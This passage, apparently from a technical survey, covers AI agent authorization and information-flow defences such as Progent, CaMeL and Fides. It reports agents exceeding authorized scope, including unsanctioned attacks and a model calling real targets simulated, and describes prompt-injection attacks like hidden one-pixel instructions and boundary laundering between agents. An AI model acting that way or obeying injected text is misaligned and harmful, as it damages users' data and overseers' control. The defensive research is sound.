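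OpenAI says Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the company's own test, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts this result with the outside findings. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because the tests differ. Together they suggest that how well a model stays within scope in one setting is a poor guide to how well it will in another.

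OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. Punto Informatico attributes the decision to this kind of unsanctioned attack. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. These press accounts of a company's internal findings are weaker evidence than AISI's rates.

### Faulty configuration or disregard of scope

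If faulty configuration explains these cases, the agents had wrong information about their limits, and correct information should have stopped them. If the models disregard scope, they should continue even when the limit is plain. The cases divide as follows:

| Case | Limit stated to the agent | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A code freeze, and an instruction to show changes first | Disregard, though live access made the damage possible |
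| Medicare portal | The portal's refusal | Disregard, along with a weak control on the portal |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Mostly configuration |
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | None | Configuration for the access, disregard for continuing |
| AISI's July test | Networks in and out of scope, but no rule on internet use | Both |
| GPT-6 Astra with rewritten instructions | Only listed, local systems | Disregard, in a simulation |

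The replays are the best evidence because they change the information and keep the rest of the situation the same. They clear Opus 4.7 of much of the blame but are strong evidence against Mythos 5. The Replit and Medicare cases are single events that nobody has publicly replayed, so they show that an agent crossed a stated limit but not how often an agent would do so.

Simulated tests raise a different doubt, because a model that correctly identifies a simulation harms nobody by attacking it and might behave better elsewhere. In a simulated copy of the package incident, Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the doubt applies to them too. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to count such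 behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model. When its targets were real, Mythos 5 also justified its actions by saying that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, but that Claude should still behave well when isolation fails. AISI (2026) likewise holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. People who know this will still make configuration errors. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI test in which a setup error gave two models more access to the simulated network than the researchers had intended. This time AISI had switched the internet off, so the extra access was confined to the exercise.

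## Authorization and least privilege at the moment of action

When an agent makes a request outside its scope, the request succeeds unless some software refuses it. That software needs a rule and the information to apply the rule, and it must be placed so that the agent cannot bypass it.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Organisations had three common ways of writing access rules before agents existed, and Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, draw on all of them.

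In *role-based access control*, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to people and programs. A rule for the report assistant might let anyone with the role "sales reporter" read approved sales records. Roles are easy to review because a company has far fewer roles than employees. But the administrator needs a role for each region to keep the European and Asian runs apart, and limiting each run to one quarter would require a role for every combination of region and quarter.

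When a request arrives, *attribute-based access control* compares properties of the requester, the resource and the circumstances. For example, an agent may read a record if the record's status is "approved" and its region matches that of the employee the agent is acting for. This one rule covers every region. A rule that refuses mail to any partner marked "in negotiation" could have stopped the June summary that strengthened Alice's firm in its price negotiations, but only if somebody had marked the partner.

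*Relationship-based access control* decides access by the links between people and things. Google's Zanzibar system stores these links in one large graph and decides requests by tracing paths through it. The rule here might let an agent mail a summary to the contact at any partner whose account the employee manages. When Alice changes jobs, someone deletes the link between her and the partner, and the rule does not change.

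Companies can combine these models, but they mostly use them for standing rules about what employees and their agents may do. The employee's grant covers only one summary and one recipient, so some component also has to check those limits.

### Why "send mail" is too coarse

Suppose the company's system correctly records the grant as a policy that allows the assistant to send summary *S* to Alice. It then issues the assistant an access token with the scope "send mail". If the assistant tries to mail *S* to Bob, the mail service checks the token's signature, audience and scope, finds them all valid, and delivers the message. The service worked correctly, but the system dropped the limits on recipient and content when it turned the policy into a token.

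Zhou and Zhang express what went wrong as a condition that every implementation should meet:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it permits. M(P) consists of the credentials and enforcement rules that implement P, and E(M(P)) is the set of all effects those controls would allow. The function α translates concrete effects, such as a message to a particular address, into the policy's terms. The condition requires that the policy permit every effect the controls would allow.

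In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains a single effect, sending *S* to Alice. The token allows sending any text to any address, so the left side also contains sending *S* to Bob. The condition fails even if the assistant never writes to Bob, so a clean log doesn't prove that the condition holds. The company could fix this by having the mail service check the recipient and content, or by putting a program in front of the service to check them.

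An implementation that blocks some permitted mail, or even all mail, still fully meets the condition, but it prevents useful work.

The translation α is easy to get wrong. If Alice's address is a mailing list, the message reaches everyone on the list, and a translation that yields only "Alice" leaves out the other recipients. Zhou and Zhang think software could check the condition automatically if the policy and the tool descriptions use a simple enough logic, α includes everything a call might touch, and no route bypasses the controls.

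They propose that each tool come with an *effect contract*, which lists the resources it may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make elsewhere. Someone has to keep the contract current. If a mail tool starts copying messages to an outside archive, it discloses them to a new party even though its name and arguments stay the same. The condition also takes the policy as given. If the employee meant a different summary, even a perfect implementation would send the wrong one.

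### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

As the comparison of the local and hosted plans showed, a plan may need all its permissions and still need more than the task does. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. The planner should look for a plan π that satisfies

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set the current grant allows. If G includes reading approved records and mailing Alice but not uploading, the local plan fits and the hosted plan does not. When several plans fit, the planner can compare how much data each accesses and discloses, its cost and the user effort it requires. When none fits, the assistant can request a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result or ask what the employee wants.

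The assistant may have to look at some data before it knows which plans would work. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first and treating any wider access as a separate request. Some plans also can't be ranked by how much access they need, because neither set of permissions contains the other. For example, one plan might use sensitive records but keep them inside the company, while another sends less sensitive records to an outside firm. The company then has to decide which exposure is worse.

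### Two agents and one purchase

Agents can exceed a limit they share even when each follows a correct rule of its own. Suppose the report needs a market dataset, and the employee allows the assistant to buy one copy. The assistant asks two purchasing agents to try different sellers and allows each to buy one copy. Both agents buy a copy, so the employee pays for two even though each agent stayed within its own limit.

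A shared count is not enough if reading it and changing it are separate steps. Both agents could read that one purchase remains before either has bought anything. Zhou and Zhang's remedy is an *atomic* reservation, which combines the check and the change in one step that no other request can interrupt:

1. Agent A asks to reserve a purchase. The system finds that one remains and lowers the number to zero in the same step.
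2. Agent B asks to reserve a purchase. The system finds none and refuses.
3. Agent A buys the dataset, and the system marks the reservation as used. If the seller declines the order, the system restores the allowance and B may try.

This works only if neither agent can buy without a reservation, so the payment service has to demand one.

If A's seller does not reply before the timeout, the purchase may or may not have gone through. If the system releases the reservation, B could buy a second copy, but if it holds the reservation forever, nobody can buy the first. The system should therefore keep the reservation while it asks the seller about the original order. If A tries again, it should reuse the order's identifier so that sellers that support this can recognise the duplicate.

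Engineers have long used these techniques in distributed systems, but they assumed that a program retries a failed request unchanged. An agent may instead choose another seller or split the order, and the old identifier won't match the new request. The reservation still prevents a second purchase if it is tied to the task rather than to a single order.

### Checks on tool calls and their arguments

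A natural place for an authorization check is between the model's proposed tool call and its execution. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three agent frameworks, the libraries on which developers build agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none authorized each call with its actual arguments, so an agent with a mail tool could email anyone. Many developers may assume that their framework already includes this check.

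Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, fill this gap with rules on tool names and arguments. In simplified notation, the report assistant's rules might be:

```text
allow read_records when region == "Europe" and status == "approved"
allow send_email when to == "alice@partner.example"
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A policy can also contain "forbid" rules, which take effect before the "allow" rules. When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns the reason to the agent, which can then continue with the rest of the task.

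Writing such rules for every request would be tedious, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and the list of tools, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and the list turns out to require reading other emails and posting on Slack. The first policy allowed only a search for that email, so it has to be expanded to permit these actions.

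*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that malicious text in a tool's result might lead Progent's update mechanism to relax the rules. Progent's current version compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′ using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. If P already allowed every call that P′ allows, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. An injected request to forward the inbox to a stranger may deceive the model that drafts the policy, but the solver will still classify the new rule as an expansion.

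The same mechanism could add the missing limit on content. Once the employee approves a draft, a further rule could require the email's body to match it exactly. Because this rule only narrows the policy, it would take effect immediately.

Progent blocks calls to the wrong tool or with the wrong arguments. It does not stop attacks that need only permitted calls, such as a hotel listing that persuades the agent to book a worse room, or attacks that only change the text of an answer. It also doesn't limit what a tool does internally once called. Its protection depends on the user's own request being honest, approvals being sensible and every call passing through it. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, calls to tools built into the agent itself are not guaranteed to pass through it.

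A stricter design takes no permissions from outside text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets an upper limit on a coding agent's authority for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output. Sub-agents can derive authority only from within that limit. An injection in a file can't influence the limit because the agent reads the file after the limit is set. The agent would also read the to-do list after that point, so a task of that kind would need a broad limit from the start.

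### Permissions derived from a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use the OAuth scopes that services already publish. MiniScope reads from a service's documentation which operations each scope authorizes. The agent submits its plan as a list of calls, and a solver selects scopes by minimising

Σ cost(v) · x_v

where x_v is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. At least one selected scope must cover each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it authorizes. Suppose a plan has to read one email and send another. A reading scope with ten operations and a sending scope with two cost 12 together, so the solver prefers them to a full-access scope with 40.

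The calculation is worth automating because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, an application can obtain authorization for 24 of the 37 operations in more than one way. Given the same documentation and plans, proprietary language models found a smallest sufficient set of scopes 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. The plans came from synthetic requests for ten real applications.

Human developers also request more permissions than their software needs. MiniScope's solver found six over-privileged configurations among the connectors examined, which link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only the ability to read messages but requested permission to modify and delete them, and Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files.

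Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, since one operation that deletes a mailbox may be worse than ten that read it. Developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best set is unique. If two sets tie, the choice between them may be arbitrary, and a user might have preferred the set that was not chosen.

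MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope she has not already granted, and then checks each call against the granted scopes. Suppose an email tells the agent to reply and then delete the message. The revised plan needs a deletion scope, so MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse. If the email instead told the agent to send a copy to Bob, the plan would need no new scope and MiniScope would allow the call. Zhu and colleagues chose these coarse permissions so that users would not have to approve every recipient. MiniScope also relies on correct documentation, tools that behave as documented and users who refuse the requests they should.

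### Permissions on the application's own resources

A rule on one mail tool does not restrict a second tool that can also send mail. Sharma and Grossman's AC4A attaches permissions to resources, so the same permission applies however an agent reaches them. A permission pairs an action with a resource, such as reading with the calendar for June 2026. Each application supplies a function that takes a call with its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts those the user has granted and allows the call only if none remain. If an agent with permission for January requests events up to 15 February, AC4A refuses the call, and its dashboard shows the user that permission for the first half of February is missing.

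AC4A also covers agents in browsers, where the website cannot tell the agent from its user. Before the agent receives a page, AC4A hides the parts that the agent has no permission to use. In a demonstration with Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet, an agent that could read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event. It could search for flights but not book one, and after it received permission to book, it still could not read the credit card.

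The researchers deliberately triggered these requests to show the checks at work, and they did not run a benchmark. They call the mappings from calls and page elements to resources the system's most significant practical limitation, because people have to write and maintain them. These mappings are easy to get wrong. In the paper's sample calendar function, any call whose name lacks words such as "create" or "update" counts as reading, so a call named "delete_event" would apparently need only read permission. On web pages, an element that nobody has mapped stays visible.

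AC4A does not catch misuse of a permission the agent holds. If a user grants write access to a date so that the agent can move one meeting, the agent can also delete another meeting on that date. The system also cannot yet express "checkout for less than $200" without defining it as a separate resource. Its protection depends on correct mappings, trustworthy applications and users granting the correct permissions.

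### Confining processes and networks

All these checks depend on the tools being trustworthy. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) consider malicious or faulty MCP servers, which often run on the user's computer with all the privileges of the agent that started them. In one attack they reproduce, a server for Google Maps contains code that builds a different network address from a list of numbers and sends the server's requests there, while the tool's name, description and arguments all look normal.

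AgentBound gives each server a manifest that lists the files, network connections and secrets the server may use, as an Android app declares its permissions. A separate program runs the server and blocks access to anything not listed. If the manifest allows the map server to contact only Google's address, the hidden connection fails. The protection added 0.6 milliseconds on average and required no changes to the servers.

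The researchers can generate manifests from a server's source code. They sent 96 of them to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. A person still has to read each manifest, because an accurate manifest for malicious code would presumably list the malicious connection too.

Confinement cannot block harmful actions that the manifest permits. A mail server has to contact the mail service, and controls at that level cannot distinguish a message to Bob from a message to Alice. AgentBound also assumes that the manifest is correct and that the server cannot escape from the program that runs it.

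The table below shows what happens to four attempts by the report assistant or one of its tools. The rules described above apply, with permission to read approved records and send mail.

| Attempt | Progent | MiniScope | AC4A | AgentBound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail the summary to Bob | Blocks it | Allows it | Blocks it if the mail application treats recipients as resources | Allows it |
| Delete a sales record | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it | Allows it if the server can reach the database |
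| Contact a stranger's server from code hidden in a tool | Has no effect | Has no effect | Has no effect | Blocks it |
| Name a confidential customer in the mail to Alice | Allows it unless a rule fixes the exact text | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

The systems complement each other because each works at a different point. None of them reliably stops the last attempt, because the assistant is allowed to read the record and to write to Alice. To stop it, the product would have to track where the customer's name came from, for example with data labels.

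### Brokers that hold the credentials

An agent that holds a mail token can leak it or use it to contact the mail service directly, bypassing all of these checks. A *credential broker* keeps the token and makes the request for the agent.

MiniScope includes such a broker. The agent receives only a session token, which Gmail would not accept but which works through MiniScope for any call within the granted scopes. When the agent makes a call with this token, MiniScope checks the call, replaces the token with the user's real credential and forwards the request. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a protocol in which each approval covers a single operation. The user approves a standardised description of the operation, and a custodian checks that approval and carries out the matching operation itself.

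A broker would prevent the kind of credential theft that occurred in Amazon's AgentCore, because the agent would hold no credentials to steal. But a hijacked agent can still misuse the credentials through the broker by requesting anything the rules permit, and a broker with loose rules becomes a confused deputy. An agent that finds an administrator key in a shared folder can also bypass the broker, unless network confinement stops it from contacting the database directly.

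The design also assumes that the broker is secure. It may hold credentials for every service the company uses, so a break-in there would be worse than one at a single agent.

### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo in 2024 to test the security and usefulness of agents. It simulates tasks in banking, Slack, travel, and an office workspace with email, calendars and files. The attacker hides instructions in data that the agent's tools return, for instance to make the agent send money. Researchers measure the share of attacks that succeed and the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes.

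Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both as the agent and as the author of the policies:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no later changes | 2.5% |
| Policy updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

They report that the agent remained useful, and that with other models its usefulness fell little or not at all. Attacks written to manipulate the policy updates succeeded only slightly more often. Only 6% of updates expanded the policy, so a reviewer would have had few requests to consider.

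Automatic approval did so well because the first policy already stops most attacks and the model that drafts the updates often ignores the injected text. The 0% is less informative than it looks, because the researchers assumed a reviewer who would recognise and reject a malicious address. They also left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards another legitimate hotel, since Progent does not claim to stop those. The result therefore covers attacks that need an unauthorized call and provides little evidence about manipulation within a permitted one.

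The attack success rate without Progent depends heavily on the model, and a developer with a more resistant model gains less in absolute terms from adding it. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent still cut the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, a reduction of more than 90%.

On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones. The researchers could eliminate these failures with handwritten rules, which suggests that the weakness lay in the drafted policy and not its enforcement.

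*SkillScope* (2026), a system that limits *skills* (reusable packages of instructions and code for agents), reports a comparable trade-off on a different test. It found that 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, about one in ten, could take actions beyond what the user's task required. Its restrictions reduced the cases in which skills did so by 88.56%, while legitimate tasks still succeeded.

### The objection that policies are hard to write and block useful work

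Critics of strict authorization can point to much of this evidence. Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, AC4A needs mappings for every application, and about a fifth of AgentBound's reviewed manifests needed correction. A developer who tires of refused calls will probably widen the permissions until the refusals stop. AC4A has a "YOLO" mode that does this automatically, with a language model granting whatever the agent was just refused. Sharma and Grossman call it insecure and recommend it only for experiments or where logging is enough protection.

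The AgentDojo results nevertheless suggest that crude policies are a large part of the problem. One of the older defences in Progent's comparison uses a model to pick the tools a task needs and removes the rest. It completed fewer tasks than Progent and let more attacks through, because it could only remove a tool or allow every use of it. A rule that permits email only to Alice lets the agent send her the message a task requires while blocking mail to an attacker.

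Better rules do not remove the burden on users. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope would ask for confirmation in 18–60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. Simulated users don't lose patience, so the burden on real users remains uncertain. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and want researchers to report wrongly refused calls, user effort and delay alongside the attacks prevented. Without those measures, researchers may report a low attack rate for an agent that people have stopped using.

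The strength of the objection depends on the task. The report assistant needs two rules, and if it unexpectedly needs a table of exchange rates and is refused, the employee only has to answer one question. A request such as "deal with my inbox" has no short list of necessary actions, so a policy for it will either interrupt the user often or allow enough actions for an attacker to exploit.

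## Controlling what happens to data after it is read

Checks on tool calls do not reliably stop the report assistant from naming a confidential customer in its mail to Alice. Information-flow control addresses this with rules on where data may go, and what it may influence, after an agent has read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares ordinary access control to a gate, because it only allows or denies an agent's request for a resource. Once the report assistant has the sales records, access control does not limit what it writes to Alice. Disclosing the records therefore needs a separate rule, which has to stay with the data as the assistant copies, summarises and stores it.

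### Labels and how they combine

The rules work on labels that software attaches to each piece of data. A confidentiality label specifies who may learn a value, and an integrity label specifies how far the value can be trusted to influence an action. The two labels are independent. For example, anyone may read a public web page, but an agent should not follow instructions it finds there. A payroll table may be completely reliable and still be secret.

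When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result needs a label too. If R is the set of permitted readers and t the level of trust, *APPA* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

A value derived from several sources may go only to people who may read all of them, and it is only as trusted as the least trusted source. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

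Suppose the report assistant retrieves a market note from a shared folder to explain a fall in sales, and the note contains a request to copy the summary to Bob.

| Data | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sales records | The employee, Alice | Trusted |
| Market note | The employee, Alice, Bob | Untrusted |
| Summary based on both | The employee, Alice | Untrusted |

A confidentiality check compares the recipients of a message with the permitted readers of its contents. A message to Alice passes, but one to Bob fails because he may not read the sales records. An integrity check examines what led to the call. The idea of writing to Bob came from the note, so the call fails this check too. The integrity check matters most when the contents are harmless. Bob may read a press release, for example, but an outsider should not be able to choose its recipients. The label also stays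 with any detail a model extracts. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a model takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address remains untrusted.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's context influenced its output, so the safe choice is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. But once the market note is in the context, every later decision counts as untrusted, including the decision to mail Alice. A strict integrity check would stop the employee's own task. CaMeL and Fides, two systems from 2025, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

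### CaMeL: the plan comes first

Debenedetti and colleagues, who had earlier built the AgentDojo benchmark, published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It develops a design that Simon Willison had proposed in 2023, with one model for planning and another for reading. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the report assistant, the steps would be:

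1. The planning model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen any records or files. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The results go into variables, and the planning model never sees them.
3. Where the plan needs something from free text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools. It can only return a value, such as a summary or an email address.
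4. The interpreter keeps tags on every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. It tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy on the tool's name, its arguments and their tags. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

The request to copy in Bob reaches only the quarantined model. The program already contains one mail call, addressed to Alice, and nothing in the note can add another. The note can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one.

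The tags matter when the plan takes a detail from untrusted text. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan is to find Bob's address in a channel's messages and write to him. An attacker who posts in the channel could make the quarantined model return a different address. The program would still run as written and send the message to the attacker, unless a policy blocks recipients whose addresses came from the channel.

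Planning in advance does not work for tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls a fundamental limitation of the design. If the employee says "do what Alice's email asks", the planning model cannot plan the steps because it has not read the email.

### Fides: the planner decides what to look at

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Fides, a system from Microsoft. Its planning model works step by step like an ordinary agent, so it can change its plan as results arrive:

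1. The planner reads the request and chooses a tool call. Its context has a label, which starts as trusted.
2. The tool returns data with labels, if necessary a separate one for each field. A file's date might be trusted and its text untrusted.
3. If a field would lower the trust of the context, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the other fields as usual.
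4. The planner can pass the hidden variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model a question about it, or open it. Opening it makes the planner's whole context untrusted.
5. Before every tool call, ordinary software checks the labels. An action with consequences must come from trusted data. A message may go out only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the contents.

The report assistant could have the quarantined model write the summary, then email Alice the variable containing it without reading the note. If the assistant did read the note, it might try to follow the request about Bob, but the software would block the email.

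The quarantined model can also give a restricted answer, such as yes or no. The planner might use it to check whether an email contains a meeting request, then select the next step based on the answer. An attacker can influence that answer, but a yes or no cannot contain instructions, so a company may choose to let the planner act on it.

These controls depend on correct labels, which somebody has to supply. Costa and colleagues inferred the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients, but acknowledged that people may have shared it more widely. A system can take labels automatically from a database with good access rules, but not from a folder of old files with no recorded owner.

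Labels on values also miss what an agent reveals by its choices. Suppose the plan is to send Alice one standard letter if a confidential customer's orders rose and another if they fell. Neither letter contains a secret, but Alice can infer the trend from the one she receives. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because blocking them would mean forbidding almost every outgoing call after an agent has read anything confidential. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that tags like CaMeL's are not enough for every plan if they follow data but ignore the plan's branches. It also finds that a refused call can leak information. In the plan the paper analyses, an attacker who could see the refused call's arguments learned something about private notes, but showing only the tool's name was harmless.

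### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, pairing each of the 97 user tasks with every attack in the same simulated environment. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attacks, while Fides with its label checks on carried out none. With the checks off, Fides carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planner from reading a hidden variable and following the instructions in it.

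That result follows largely from the design and from how the researchers set the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive in data labeled as trusted. A company doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successful attacks against Fides with the checks on. The researchers excluded these because they thought the benchmark's scoring was wrong or policy permitted the actions.

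The protection was expensive. The table shows the share of user tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | Fides with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

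Hiding untrusted text restored much of the task completion lost to the checks, except in travel. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaves, so the checks did not reduce the ordinary agent's completion rate there, but GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in Fides. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. A better model cannot make every task possible, however, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

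*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of comparison is unfair to the protected agents. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve consequential actions, so an unprotected agent's score assumes unlimited human help. The researchers instead counted the tasks that agents finished without any approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, and Fides finished 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, which extends Fides by telling the planner which labels and policies apply, finished 59.1%. The researchers did not test real users, and assumed that a person would approve every blocked call in a task that ended well.

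*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports how CaMeL affects task success in systems where one agent hands parts of a task to several others, with CaMeL running in each agent. On 112 professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, presumably because stronger models are better at writing a program for data they have not seen.

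The same researchers found a way around CaMeL. They asked a group of three agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary, with the hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan. The report assistant would be open to the same attack if it pasted its draft into an instruction to the reviewing agent.

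Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The added loss on AssetOpsBench was 3.2 points. None of these runs used CaMeL's data policies, so they test whether an attacker can change the plan, not whether the tags stop a leak. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, perhaps more because the attacks are old than because the model is robust.

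### Declassification and endorsement

If labels could only become stricter, a busy agent would soon be unable to do anything. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this effect, called label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated groups of agents, without language models, in which each agent kept the most sensitive label it had encountered. Direct links between agents reduced label creep because data passed through fewer agents, but they also added connections to monitor. Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents helped too, but even the best arrangement could not prevent label creep.

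Practical systems therefore allow exceptions. *Declassification* releases restricted data to people whom its label excludes. The employee might let Alice see a regional total, even though some of the underlying records are confidential. *Endorsement* lets a system treat untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. The employee might check a table of exchange rates from a website, then let the assistant use it.

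These exceptions carry much of the risk because they switch off the guarantee where an attacker most wants it off. In Prudentia, a user can endorse a document before the planner opens it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action separately. But that endorsement would also cover an eleventh item hidden in white text. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because, they argue, whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Users approve particular messages instead.

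Short answers are also exceptions. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that queries a source about whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only yes or no. That one bit determines whether confidential data leaves the company. Limiting the answer to one bit keeps out injected instructions but doesn't give the source authority to approve the release.

Researchers also try to make exceptions automatically. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed half of the label creep but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. *GIF* (2026) tests a language model as the judge of whether an influence is harmful, so the guarantee again depends on a model's judgement. APPA limits the damage from a classifier's mistakes by setting in advance how far the classifier may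 relax a label. For example, a company could allow a classifier to clear a document for all employees but never for outsiders.

### Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel

Many developers will not build full label tracking. Willison (2025) offers a simpler test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once, because an attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

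The rule treats an agent as if its whole context had one label. It is especially useful because a developer can apply it to a list of tools before writing any policy. It also describes real failures well. EchoLeak needed all three conditions, and so did an attack described by Willison, which PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's programming tool, Antigravity. A web page disguised as an integration guide contained instructions in text one pixel high. They led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and use its browser to send them to a malicious site.

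The rule is both too strict and too lax to be a complete policy. It would forbid the report assistant, which reads sales records and partners' documents and sends mail, even if the assistant can send mail only to Alice. A strict recipient list makes the mail tool nearly useless to a stranger, but Alice or someone who has taken over her account could still use it.

The rule is too lax because it concerns only theft. An agent that reads untrusted email and can delete records can do serious harm without access to private data or an outward channel. Developers may also overlook an outward channel, as with the image addresses in EchoLeak. Several agents can also meet the three conditions together when no single agent meets them all, as in the attack on Peters-Gill and colleagues' three agents. The rule works best as a warning at the design stage. A developer who finds all three conditions should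 remove one if the task allows it, and otherwise needs the finer controls.

### Retrieval and shared channels

Many assistants answer questions by searching a company's documents and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt. The search index is a copy of the documents, and unless the developer copies the access rules too, every employee can search every document.

The product should filter documents by permission before passing any text to the model. The index should store each document's permitted readers next to its text, and the search should consider only what the person asking may read. Because permissions change, the product should also check the original document's current rules before using a passage. Retrieving everything and telling the model to withhold what the user may not see replaces a product control with a model safeguard, and a persistent user may persuade the model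 to reveal the restricted text.

Filtering by the user's permissions prevents the assistant from showing her documents she isn't allowed to read. It doesn't control what she may share with others, so the assistant still needs a check before it emails Alice. It also doesn't block prompt injections, since the employee in EchoLeak was allowed to read the email that carried the attack.

A shared channel needs a stricter filter. Suppose the employee asks the assistant about European sales in a chat with a colleague from the Asian office and an outside contractor. Only she is allowed to read the answer, but all three will see it. Costa and colleagues' confidentiality rule covers this case, because everyone in a group chat is a reader of the channel. The assistant should therefore search only the documents that every member is allowed to read. In a channel with two hundred members, that may leave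 very few documents, so a sensible product would offer to answer the employee privately. People who join later can often read old messages too, and a permission check at the time of posting does not cover them.

### Long-term memory

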